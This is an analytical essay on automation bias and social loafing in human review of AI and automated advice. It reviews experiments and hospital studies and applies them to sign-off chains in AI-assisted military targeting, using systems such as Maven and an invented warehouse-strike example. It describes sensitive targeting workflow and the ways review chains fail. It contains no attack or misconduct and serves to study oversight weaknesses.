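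When the two sources differed in reliability, a large majority of students followed the more reliable one. When the sources were equally reliable, the students showed no overall preference for the computer. Students used the contrary evidence sensibly when it was set out for them, so Skitka concludes that the people in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges. If that carries over to plan review, putting the date of the database record beside the words "rocket depot, active" could help more than adding another signature.

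However, answering a questionnaire is much easier than flying. Both sources in the engine scenario also recommended doing something, whereas in the simulator the aid usually recommended an action when the gauges indicated that none was needed. Some commission errors may therefore reflect a preference for acting over waiting. An engagement plan is slanted toward action in the same way, because the software proposes a strike and a reviewer who objects is arguing for doing nothing.

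### Professional pilots

Students flying for course credit have little reason to care about a missed gauge, and most have never worked as a crew. Mosier and colleagues ran a parallel study, published in 2001, with professional pilots at NASA's Ames Research Center. According to Skitka, automation bias was a problem in these crews too.

But every crew in the study of pilots had two members, and no comparable pilots flew alone. The study therefore shows that trained crews still make these errors, but not how many the second pilot prevented. The crews would still have shown automation bias even if each co-pilot had stopped half of the errors a lone pilot would have made.

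Aviation Today describes such an error in other simulator trials, on flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The cockpit display falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would confirm a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, yet they answered on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. They knew the rule, which is another reason to doubt that reminding reviewers of their duty to verify will achieve much.

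In a separate simulator study that Aviation Today cites, 75% of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists. The study varied the equipment and did not examine crew size, but the 50-point gap suggests that a tool's design can matter a great deal even with trained people in the cockpit.

### Groups advised by AI models

The flight aid followed a script, but researchers have since run similar comparisons using predictions from statistical and machine-learning systems, and with groups whose members talk before deciding. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several American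 states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone. The others formed 92 groups, 49 of three people and 43 of two, and discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the cases in the pool. When it was wrong, individuals followed it 53% of the time and groups 68%. Groups also followed it more often when it was right, rejecting 24% of its correct predictions, while individuals rejected 37%. These two effects nearly cancelled out, so groups were right 57.8% of the time and individuals 55.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

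The way groups settle disagreements, rather than social loafing, may explain most of the 68%. Chiang and colleagues found in the chat logs that some groups who couldn't agree followed the machine. Suppose each person decides exactly as they would alone, a group of three follows its majority, and a group of two follows the machine whenever its members disagree. The table compares the results expected under this rule with the actual results.

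| | Follow the tool when it is wrong | Follow the tool when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| One person, observed | 53% | 63% |
| Three people, majority wins (calculated) | 54% | 69% |
| Two people, tool breaks ties (calculated) | 78% | 86% |
| The experiment's mix of groups (calculated) | 65% | 77% |
| Groups, observed | 68% | 76% |

The calculated figures are close to the observed ones, even though the calculation assumes that no one tries less hard in a group. It shows that a group can defer more to a machine than its members would alone, simply because it needs a way to settle disagreements. It doesn't prove that the groups worked this way, since it treats all cases as equally difficult and the members' opinions as unrelated, and the close match could be a coincidence.

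A chain of sign-offs where any reviewer can refuse works differently. If three people each independently accepted 53% of wrong predictions, all three would accept only 15% of them. So the 68% figure does not apply directly to a headquarters. It is more relevant to a planning cell that has to agree on one recommendation, particularly if an officer who is outnumbered or tied with a colleague settles the disagreement by citing the software.

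Groups and individuals were similarly accurate partly because COMPAS was weak. If a tool were right 90% of the time, and people accepted its correct and incorrect advice at the same rates as they did COMPAS's, groups would be right about 72% of the time and individuals about 61%. Groups would be clearly more accurate overall but would still let through 68% of the tool's errors, compared with 53% for individuals. The share of errors let through is what matters to someone sleeping above a building misidentified as a depot.

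Other features of the experiment call for caution. The two conditions were no longer quite random samples, because some 22 of the 93 people who worked alone had been assigned to groups that never formed, and the groups of two had started as groups of three. Members of the two conditions had, however, performed alike in practice. Each person or group judged only six cases, for a bonus of 40 cents per correct answer, and nobody could have checked a prediction against outside evidence.

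After learning the outcomes, group members gave COMPAS more credit for correct decisions than individuals did, and themselves less. For wrong decisions, groups and individuals did not differ significantly in how they divided responsibility between themselves and the tool, so the groups did not seem to shift more blame onto it. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they correctly overruled COMPAS, which might make an objection easier to defend.

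Chiang and colleagues also compared groups whose members had weighed race and the seriousness of the charge differently in an earlier task with groups whose members had weighed them alike. The more varied groups relied less on COMPAS but were no more accurate. Disagreement alone evidently didn't improve accuracy when no one had better information. The same limit may apply to remedies that introduce disagreement artificially, such as the AI devil's advocate that Chiang, Lu and colleagues tested later in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*.

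### Where groups did better

Groups did better than individuals in a small experiment with logic puzzles. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026), in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, gave 19 puzzles to 22 students working alone and to groups of four. All of them received advice from an apparent chatbot whose answers the researchers had written in advance. Thirteen answers were right and six were wrong. The first nine were all right, to build trust before the errors began.

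Everyone first answered each puzzle privately. The students working alone then saw the advice and gave a final answer. Some groups saw the advice and then had two minutes to discuss it. Other groups discussed the puzzle for a minute and gave an answer before seeing the advice, then had another minute to reconsider.

Students working alone finished with 69.1% correct, about the same as the simulated AI. Groups that saw the AI's advice before talking reached 78.9%, and groups that talked first reached 75%. Natali and colleagues report that groups were less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Groups that talked first made this mistake less often than groups that saw the advice first, but they also rejected good advice more often.

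The paper reports six groups, although its statistics imply seven, three that saw the advice first and four that talked first. Both types of group scored higher than the AI alone, but this could be chance. The tests also treat the 19 answers from one group as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. With so few groups, a difference of four percentage points between the two types is almost no evidence about which order is better.

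Natali and colleagues call discussion with peers the most powerful boost to performance, but the numbers for the groups who talked first don't clearly support that. Combining the members' private answers, with more weight on confident ones, gave 38 errors. Discussion reduced these to 32, and 19 remained after the AI's advice and another minute of talk. The bigger improvement came once the AI's answers were available, even though the AI was wrong on nearly a third of the puzzles.

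Groups most likely resisted wrong advice here, but not in the COMPAS experiment, because the answer to a logic puzzle can be demonstrated. One student who sees the pattern can explain it, and the others can confirm it in seconds. Nobody in a chatroom can demonstrate that a defendant will reoffend. Some errors in an engagement plan can be demonstrated in the same way as a puzzle answer, such as a coordinate that falls in a river. This is partly true of the warehouse record too. Anyone can see that fourteen months is a long time once a colleague has pointed out the date, but somebody has to open the record first.

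Teams of experts have also been good at resisting bad advice. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a trivia tournament for 23 experienced players in nine teams of up to three. Each team picked two AI agents for each round from a pool of 16, whose accuracy on the questions ranged from 30% to 80%. For part of each match, the people agreed on an answer before seeing the agents' suggestions, and then gave a final answer.

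Across 1,440 such decisions, Gor and colleagues measured over-reliance, where a team dropped its own correct answer for an agent's wrong one, at 1.7%. Under-reliance, where a team kept a wrong answer when an agent offered the right one, was 3.9%. The 1.7% is not comparable with the 68% in the COMPAS experiment, because the 68% includes every case where a group agreed with a wrong prediction, even if its members would have made the same mistake unaided.

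The tournament had no solo players, so it can't show that teamwork was responsible. The players were experts, they committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and they could see how often each agent was right. Practice seems to have helped, since their error rate fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Military reviewers rarely get that kind of feedback, because a bad approval may not be discovered until months after the strike, if ever.

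Even with quick feedback, teams were slow to withdraw trust. In another part of the game, the agents could answer on the team's behalf unless the team muted them. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but 73% of the muting decisions came later than was optimal, often after the agent had lost the team points.

In 5.5% of cases, discussion led the team to the right final answer although its first answer and both agents' suggestions had all been wrong. The simple redundancy models in the previous section leave this out, because in them a team can catch an error only if at least one member catches it individually. A team that talks can also combine what its members know into an answer none of them had, as when an analyst knows the age of the record and a fires officer remembers that the rocket unit moved last spring.

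The most worrying result for plan review is that under-reliance rose to 64.5% when a team's first answer was wrong and one of its two agents gave the same wrong answer. Strong teams were especially prone to this. When people and agents disagreed, the agents' stated confidence was almost useless for telling who was right. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped more, making teams 12% more likely to give up a wrong answer.

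The agents ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have overtaken, so their error rates are out of date. The effect of false confirmation may still apply, and it could mislead an analyst who remembers the warehouse as a depot because it was listed that way in the same database the software uses.

Adding AI advisers instead of people creates a similar problem. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), individuals made predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. On an income-prediction task, three advisers raised accuracy from about 71% to 74%, but participants were not significantly more accurate with five than with one. One participant described changing an answer whenever all three AIs disagreed with it, which is sensible only if the AIs don't all make the same mistake.

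## Experiments and hospital studies on double checking

The flight-simulator studies counted mistakes, so they did not show whether the second person had looked at the gauges. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin record checking directly. In their simulated control room, participants have to click a button to see the raw data behind the machine's diagnosis. The software logs every click, so the researchers can compare how often people check when they work alone with how often they check when they believe a partner is checking the same thing.

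### Bystanders and social loafing

Research on why people are less likely to act when others are present goes back to two experiments from 1968. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students talk over an intercom and played a recording in which one speaker seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were.

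The victim needs only one listener to help. If each listener decides independently at these rates, the victim gets help 85% of the time with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The number of listeners would then make almost no difference, as in the special case of Cheng's model where teams of any size miss the same number of errors.

In the other experiment, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968), smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three quarters of those sitting alone reported it, but when three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups. The sample is tiny, but the groups did much worse than students on their own, probably because the students could see each other. Anyone who checked how the others were reacting saw two people calmly filling in forms. Three signatures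 on a plan may reassure a commander in the same way.

Social loafing concerns how hard people work once they have started. *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)* (Bertović, 2016) describes Ringelmann's early rope-pulling measurements, in which pairs fell 7% short of their combined strength and groups of eight fell 51% short. Bad timing could explain some of that loss, but effort still dropped when later researchers had people pull alone while believing that others were pulling too. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports the same effect for shouting. People who thought one other person was shouting with them made 82% as much noise as they did alone.

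Karau and Williams (1993) pooled 78 such studies in *Social Loafing* and found that working in a group reduced effort by a moderate 0.44 standard deviations, so about two thirds of people working alone put in more effort than the average person in a group. People loafed less when they cared about the task or when others could identify their contribution, and they sometimes worked harder than usual if they expected a partner to do badly.

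### Counting cross-checks

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, gave 36 people, nearly all students, three jobs in a simulated chemical plant. Two of the jobs, mental arithmetic and looking after a set of coolant valves, kept them busy. The third was to supervise an automated system, which displayed the supposed state of a reaction chamber, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. Participants could verify this by opening two readings, but only if they started within five seconds.

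Some participants worked alone, while others had a partner at the next workstation, behind a partition, who supervised the same system. The partners couldn't talk, and the researchers told them that only the team's result would count. A trial counted as checked if at least one partner had opened both readings.

The table shows the averages over 144 trials, along with two calculated figures for comparison.

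| | Full cross-checks | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Person working alone | 112.3 | 78% |
| One member of a pair | 84.6 | 59% |
| Pair combined, observed | 125.0 | 87% |
| Pair combined, if the members' checks were unrelated (calculated) | 119.5 | 83% |
| Pair combined, if both worked as hard as people alone (calculated) | 137.0 | 95% |

Each member of a pair did 25% fewer checks than a person working alone, the same loss assumed in the earlier arithmetic on reduced effort. With that loss, a pair beats one person only if the lone person's rate is below about 89%. Here it was 78%, so the model predicts a small advantage for pairs, and they did have one.

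Cymek and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the 125 checks made by pairs and the 112 made by people working alone. They concluded that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person, which is a stronger conclusion than the data support. Pairs left 40% fewer trials unchecked (19 compared with 32), but the experiment was too small to establish whether that reduction was real. The comparison also has as many data points as there were participants, which suggests that it counted each pair's score twice, inflating the sample size. A fairer reading is that loafing removed about half of the improvement the pairs could have had.

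More worryingly, people working alone checked slightly more often as the 48-minute session went on, while members of pairs checked slightly less often. The pairs' lead was clear for about the first eight minutes and then almost disappeared. The experiment does not show whether the decline would continue over a whole shift.

The questionnaires show that people find it hard to notice their own loafing. Members of pairs knew they were not solely responsible for the supervision, but they reported about as much motivation as people working alone, felt about as liable for the result and rated their own performance about as highly. If a commander asked reviewers whether they were still checking properly, those who were checking a quarter less might honestly say yes.

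The automated system in this experiment never failed, so the results measure effort but not errors caught. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reports an earlier, similar test of 46 people that included surprise failures. Those who thought a partner was also monitoring did fewer cross-checks and were more likely to miss the failures.

### Expecting individual feedback

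The best-known Berlin study, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), reports two experiments in which participants had actual failures to find. People who shared the monitoring and expected only the team to be evaluated found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when Cymek combined both partners' detections, the teams did no better than one person.

By the same arithmetic as before, if people working alone found fewer than 89% of the failures, pairs should still have done slightly better, unless both partners tended to skip the same trials. Partners might well have done this, for instance whenever the other tasks became demanding for both at once. A small advantage for pairs could also have gone undetected, as in the 2016 experiment.

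Cymek told another group that they would receive feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. Their monitoring and detection were similar to those of people working alone, and the teams now had an advantage. The shared task was otherwise the same, so this is good evidence that much of the loss came from motivation. Manzey and colleagues had found a similar but partial effect in their smaller experiment.

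Bertović describes a study by Marold (2011) in which participants monitored less when they had a partner, even one described as motivated. Participants put in more effort when Marold hinted that the partner might loaf.

Individual feedback seems attractive because it needs no extra reviewers, but it would be harder to give at a headquarters than in the Berlin study. The researchers there knew which diagnoses were wrong, while a headquarters usually doesn't know which of yesterday's plans were. It could plant errors and give reviewers feedback on whether they caught them, or give feedback on how often each reviewer opened the underlying evidence. The second measure is easier to collect, but reviewers could more easily do well on it by opening the evidence without thinking about it.

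Being evaluated can also slow people down. Bertović cites a study in which experienced inspectors spent hours on an area they would normally have finished much faster, because they feared their superiors would judge their results. The inspectors returned to something like their usual behaviour once the researchers promised anonymity. This extra care may be welcome for a warehouse due to be hit tomorrow night, but a staff has no time for it when the target will move in ten minutes.

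### Checks made one after another

The Berlin partners worked in parallel, whereas the officers who approve an engagement plan usually act in turn. The first officer can rely on a later reviewer to catch mistakes, and the second can rely on the work already done.

In *Sequential human redundancy*, Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested how well the second of two checkers performs. In their experiment, described in *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek and colleagues, 2023), two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other, and the second could see how well the first had done. When the first person made almost no errors, the second checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

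Suppose 5% of products are defective and the first checker catches 95% of the defects. Only one product in 400 then has a defect that the first checker missed. A second checker who inspects every product will work for a long time without finding anything new, and will come to think the inspections are pointless. Hiding the first checker's results from the second would at least remove the evidence for that conclusion.

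In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs (1997) had students check transcripts containing 12 planted errors. Some worked alone, while others believed that another student, a faculty member or a computer would check the same transcript before or after them. According to Bertović, people made more errors when they thought they had a reliable partner than when they worked alone or had a less reliable one. They also loafed less when their own contribution was identifiable. Conte and Jacobs concluded that a backup can either strengthen or obscure a person's accountability, and that people who felt more accountable spent longer on the task and were more accurate.

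#### Why trainee inspectors did not slacken

Bertović's own experiments seem to contradict these results. Her participants, mostly trainees in non-destructive testing, looked for flaws in ultrasound images of parts of copper canisters for storing spent nuclear fuel.

In one experiment, 29 people examined the same 20 images twice, once believing they were working alone and once believing a partner would do the task after them. Both times, they missed an average of about one of the 37 flaws. This is only weak evidence that going first does no harm, because an improvement or a decline would be hard to detect when people miss so few flaws. Each person also did both versions within a short time and may have repeated what they did before.

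In the other experiment, 55 people checked a report that another inspector had supposedly written. Bertović had put 13 errors in it: three missing flaws, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms. She told half of the participants that the inspector had years of experience, expecting them to check less carefully. The two groups performed alike, and both detected more flaws than the supposed inspector and reported fewer false ones. Bertović interprets this as people working harder to make up for a poor partner.

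That interpretation is possible, but the comparison can't establish it, because anyone who looks at the images at all is likely to improve a report with so many mistakes. Showing extra effort would have required a control group that checked the same material without a supposedly poor partner, and Bertović acknowledges that the experiment had none. The participants also ended up with as many sizing errors as the report they were checking, so whatever effort they made did not reduce those errors.

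The quality of the earlier work probably explains most of the disagreement. Cymek and Manzey's second checkers followed someone who was nearly always right, while Bertović's followed someone whose errors amounted to about a third of the task. Only five of Bertović's 55 checkers thought the supposed inspector had done better than they had. The inspector's stated years of experience apparently mattered much less to them than the visible mistakes.

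The job may also have mattered. Bertović's trainees had only one task at a time, and many saw it as useful for their careers. The Berlin participants in the parallel experiments had two other tasks to do at the same time, so every cross-check took attention away from those.

If this explanation is right, a good first reviewer makes the next one less careful. A legal reviewer may check an analyst's work less carefully when the analyst is wrong once a month than when the analyst is wrong every day. The team could still let fewer errors through, because the better analyst makes fewer, but the legal reviewer would be more likely to miss each one.

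### Following a robot

In an engagement plan, software often does the first inspection. *Lean back or lean in?* tested that arrangement with 42 students who looked for defects on images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The others received boards on which an industrial robot named Panda had supposedly already marked the defects in red, though the researchers had placed the marks themselves.

Panda marked every defect in the first three quarters of the experiment and then missed five. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while students following Panda found 3.3. The average number missed therefore more than doubled, from about 0.8 to 1.7.

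Overall, Panda and a student together still found more defects than students alone, about 94 of the 96 compared with about 80%. Skitka's solo experiment showed the same pattern.

Both groups spent about the same time on each image and uncovered about 90% of its area. They reported similar effort and feelings of responsibility. The difference, if real, was in how attentively they looked, which the researchers could not measure. A headquarters that logs which files its reviewers open would therefore miss this kind of lapse.

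The evidence for a real difference is modest. The reported p-value of 0.029 matches a one-sided test, which checks only whether people performed worse with the robot. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Students following Panda may have done worse because they had less practice at spotting unmarked defects and less reason to expect them, rather than because they loafed. They had seen none on the first 240 boards, while students working alone had spent more than an hour finding defects themselves. Those following Panda might have done just as badly if the marks had come with no mention of a partner. The distinction may not matter much for plan review, since reviewers of reliable software would be in the same position.

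The researchers expect motivation to fall much further during long, routine shifts with little monitoring, according to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*. Cymek added that the researchers needed to test their assumptions with skilled workers in real workplaces.

### Checking together and checking apart

Bertović quotes a German nuclear safety standard that requires the plant owner and an authorised inspector each to perform and evaluate manual ultrasonic tests independently. In practice, the two inspectors often know each other and what earlier inspections found. Experts from other industries told her that a supervisor usually checks only the reporting sheet. This check can catch an inconsistent entry but not a flaw the inspector never reported.

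In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes, looking for trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Interruptions made no measurable difference.

People also did better at matching one piece of information against another than at analysing and combining information. Comparing a target's coordinates with those in the folder is a matching task. Deciding whether a building is still a rocket depot takes analysis, so a staff that is very good at checking coordinates may still be poor at this.

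The rail experiment compares two kinds of pair but doesn't show how much better either was than one person. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* that high-consequence industries have used double checks for decades. Watson and Sides write in *Check Mate* that confidence in these checks persists despite a lack of supporting evidence.

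### Nurses' double checks

Hospitals offer better evidence from professionals at work, because many require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024) distinguishes between independent and primed checks. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by holding up a syringe and saying "five milligrams, yes?"

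The review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) found too little evidence to say that double checks led to fewer errors or less harm than single checks. Only one of the three good-quality studies linked double checking with fewer errors.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) then published a much larger study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*. Observers in a children's hospital followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who didn't know which doses nurses had double-checked compared the observers' notes with the medical records to find errors.

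Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check than with an incomplete check or none, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction in the odds to a 21% increase.

Only 36 of those 3,563 doses (1%) received an independent check, while 92.5% received a primed one. The study therefore provides very little evidence about whether independent checks work. It does show that a hospital can require double checks, and get them nearly every time, while hardly any of them are independent. A headquarters that counted its signatures would also have difficulty telling independent checks from primed ones.

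Double-checking was optional for the other 1,577 doses, and nurses chose to do it for about a quarter of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked than for those they didn't, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible reason is that nurses pay more attention when they ask for a check because something worries them. But nurses who ask for a check may also be more careful in general, and an observational study can't fully separate the two explanations.

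The voluntary checks fit the Joint Chiefs of Staff's advice to reserve vetting for targets with a particular risk. They also suggest a limit to that approach, since people don't ask for a second opinion on a record that looks ordinary.

### Second readers for scans

In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every scan. A second reading helps most when misses are partly random, because a fresh look then has a fair chance of succeeding. Wolfe and colleagues (2024) tested whether misses are random by showing people the same difficult search images twice. People missed the same target twice about as often as random lapses would predict, so a second look could correct most errors.

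Two people can benefit in the same way without any contact. The Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy* describes experiments by Corbett and Munneke on airport baggage and mammograms, in which combining the judgements of two people who didn't know they were working together greatly improved detection. The baggage test used only 16 novices, who saw each image for half a second, so the size of the benefit may be quite different for professionals.

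Recent Swedish studies replaced one of the human readers with AI. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) had two radiologists and an AI system read the scans of 55,581 women. If any reader flagged a scan, radiologists discussed whether to call the woman back. The two radiologists would have found 250 cancers, one radiologist with the AI 261, and all three readers 269. Adding a second radiologist to one radiologist and the AI therefore increased the number of cancers found by eight, or about 3%.

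The MASAI trial used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. Most scans went to one radiologist, and those with the highest risk scores went to two. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång and colleagues, 2023) reported early results on about 80,000 women. Radiologists detected 244 cancers in the AI-supported group, compared with 203 under ordinary double reading, and did 44% less reading in the AI-supported group. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, the AI-supported group also had no more cancers appear between screenings than the double-reading group, which is a better test of what the readers had missed.

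These results come from real patients and are the strongest in favour of using a machine as one of the checkers, but they depend on how the radiologists use it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists scans with a supposed AI assessment attached. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the assessment was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced ones fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists saw the machine's answer before giving their own, much as every officer who reviews the warehouse sees the label "rocket depot, active".

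### Differences between these settings and targeting

In most of the loafing experiments, partners do exactly the same job. Officers who approve an engagement plan have different jobs, and Bertović lists making a unique contribution among the things that reduce loafing. The fires officer knows that nobody else will check the fuze, so he has little reason to check it less carefully. Loafing seems more likely on questions for which everyone is partly responsible, such as whether the building still looks like a depot. The analyst has formally answered that question, so the others may feel free not to check it themselves.

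Officers also sign their names, while many experimental participants were anonymous. Signing should help somewhat. However, a signature identifies who approved the plan, whereas the Berlin feedback groups expected an evaluation of how well each member had checked. The nurses were also identifiable professionals, with a child's safety at stake, yet nearly all of their required double checks were primed.

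Feedback is probably the largest difference between scanning for cancer and choosing targets. A biopsy can establish within weeks whether a suspicious scan showed cancer, and screening programmes later learn of many cancers that the readers missed. They can use these results to measure each reader's accuracy, human or machine, and to decide where to add a second reader. A targeting staff may never learn who was inside a building, so it can't simply copy MASAI and assign more reviewers to the plans with the highest risk scores. It would first need evidence that those plans are the most likely to be wrong.

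Participants in the experiments could also have found the correct answer by checking. In Berlin the second reading was one click away, and the missed defects were visible to anyone who looked closely at the circuit boards. Careful checking can also catch some errors in a plan, such as a mistyped coordinate or a fuze that doesn't suit the target. The out-of-date warehouse record is more like a vial that the pharmacy has mislabelled, because two nurses can read the label independently, with full attention, and both will still give the wrong drug.

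## How intelligence, fires and legal sign-offs affect one another

A chain of sign-offs can work like the mislabelled vial, because each office labels the plan for the next one and later reviewers mostly rely on the label. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a real analyst, fires officer and lawyer review plans with planted errors. The evidence comes from doctrine, software documents, interviews and journalism. These sources are fairly good on what reviewers see and how fast they work, but much weaker on how many errors they miss.

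### How a plan moves through Maven

Maven gives its users one live map that combines many kinds of data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition software puts a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst is supposed to check the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or units that could strike. The user compares them on time, distance and fuel, picks one and orders the strike without leaving the program.

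For *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had helped develop Maven. She describes a digital workflow that runs from analysts to the people who choose targets, then to firing units, and back to analysts who assess the damage. The screen changes with the user's role and clearance. *Kill chain*, an essay based on public demonstrations and training material, adds that three clicks turn a point on the map into a formal detection. The target then moves from left to right across columns for each stage of the process.

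Palantir, which builds Maven's main software, describes a similar board in its brochure for another product, *Target Workbench* (2023). The customer decides which approvals a sensitive target needs, and permissions determine which columns each person sees. In the brochure's example, an imagery analyst sees only "In Investigation" and "Sent for Approval". The program can also warn users when intelligence is getting old.

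Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* also describes an automated check that Palantir built for nearby civilian sites. The check searches within a user-chosen distance of the target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. It always includes the no-strike list, but the user chooses what other data to search and how many times to run it. A result of "nothing found" therefore means little to a reviewer who doesn't know which lists the software searched. Because the no-strike list can be out of date, Palantir suggests adding phone locations, recent photographs and reports from aid workers.

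### The warehouse plan, desk by desk

Suppose the invented warehouse plan passes through a system like this. What each reviewer sees follows from the doctrine and software described above, but the reviewers' assumptions about each other are guesses made for this example.

The analyst sees drone images, a little phone traffic and a record, written by someone else fourteen months ago, that reads "rocket depot, active". The images confirm the building's location and show lorries coming and going, as they would at a flour store. She assumes that the original author had good evidence and that the software would have warned her if the record were out of date. But if the age warning is set at eighteen months, no warning appears.

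The fires officer sees a validated target and a ranked list of ways to hit it. He has to decide how to destroy rockets stored in a two-storey building, so he takes the rockets as given. He assumes that the analyst has established what the building is and that the lawyer will assess any risk to civilians. His careful choices, such as a delayed fuze and an impact time of 02:40, also make the plan look better researched, but they add no evidence about what is inside the building.

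The legal adviser sees a statement of facts that includes a military objective, a forecast of no civilian deaths and an automated check that found no school or hospital nearby. She may reason very well from those facts, but she assumes that the analyst has established how the building is used now and that whoever made the forecast counted everyone likely to be inside. If somebody had added phone locations to the automated check, it might have shown her that several phones stayed in the "depot" every night.

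The commander sees a summary and three approvals. He inherits all the earlier reviewers' judgments and probably assumes that any serious doubt would have reached him, though he may know less about the warehouse than anyone else in the chain.

In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar argues that people can judge whether a target is lawful when a tool only displays information, but not when a system hands them a finished target profile, because the person approving it lacks the context that gave the data meaning. Villar did not observe any reviewers, and Maven seems to both display information and produce finished profiles. An analyst can open the imagery, but later reviewers may see mainly the finished package, so Villar's objection probably applies more strongly to them.

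Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, are more favourable to the technology. Drawing partly on seven interviews with Danish and American experts, they recommend that Denmark use more of it, but that commanders learn how each system was trained and tested and what its risks are. This would help a commander judge how often the software is wrong in general, but he would still have to ask somebody about this particular warehouse.

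### Four ways one sign-off can weaken another

#### Nobody owns the whole plan

Doctrine documents the division of labour, but the claim that errors go unnoticed between the specialties is only a natural inference. In the warehouse plan, for example, no one is clearly responsible for checking whether anybody lives in the depot.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each of three specialists catches 80% of errors in their own field and 10% of errors outside it, and that their misses are independent. Together they would catch 84% of errors that fall within one specialist's field, but only 27% of errors outside all three fields.

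#### Reviewers read earlier approvals as evidence

An earlier approval is evidence that a plan is sound, so later reviewers have good reason to feel reassured by it. Suppose 1 in 20 plans names the wrong target, and the analyst stops four fifths of those while passing every sound plan. Of the plans that reach the next desk, only about 1 in 96 is wrong.

The commander will underestimate the risk of a wrong plan if he treats all three signatures as checks on the target's identity when only the analyst checked it. Three independent checks of that quality would leave about 1 wrong plan in 2,400, but the analyst's check alone leaves 1 in 96, which is 25 times as many. The commander could make this mistake even if everyone before him had worked hard and told the truth.

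The laboratory evidence for this mechanism comes from Cymek and Manzey, who found that people check less when they follow a nearly faultless first inspector. The mechanism's role in headquarters is an inference, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff's rule on vetting suggests that they saw the same danger.

#### Everyone uses the same screen

Palantir, quoted by CSIS, describes Maven's screens as sharing "a live, synchronized view" of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that in that war Maven also identified the best-placed unit for a given target and generated options for the direction of attack and the munitions. The fires officer and the analyst therefore both started from Maven's output.

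It is less clear that a shared screen makes reviewers miss the same errors. The old arrangement had serious faults. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. They also moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems, and could mistype a coordinate each time. *Kill chain* argues that this friction was useful because people who have to reconcile conflicting reports learn to judge them. Both effects are plausible, but neither side offers a count of errors before and after the shared screen was introduced.

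A shared map that draws on 179 sources could make reviewers less dependent on each other if they opened different sources, but the number of sources makes no difference if four people all read the same summary line.

Restricted views could also hide a doubt from the person best able to resolve it. For example, an analyst who sees only her own two columns may never learn that the lawyer hesitated over the plan. Palantir's brochure describes the restriction, but this consequence is an inference, and members of a well-run staff would call each other to settle the doubt.

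#### Too little time per plan

Of the four mechanisms, time pressure has the most direct evidence from deployed systems. Probasco reports that army leaders hope firing units will make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. *Kill chain* divides that among the roughly 20 people in the exercise's targeting cell, which gives each person 72 seconds per decision. If the same 20 people had to provide four sign-offs on every target, they would have 18 seconds for each sign-off. A fifth would cut that to about 14. The thousand decisions an hour is a goal, not a measured rate, and the lawyers and commander may not be among the 20, but any headquarters that adds sign-offs without adding people will have less time for each one.

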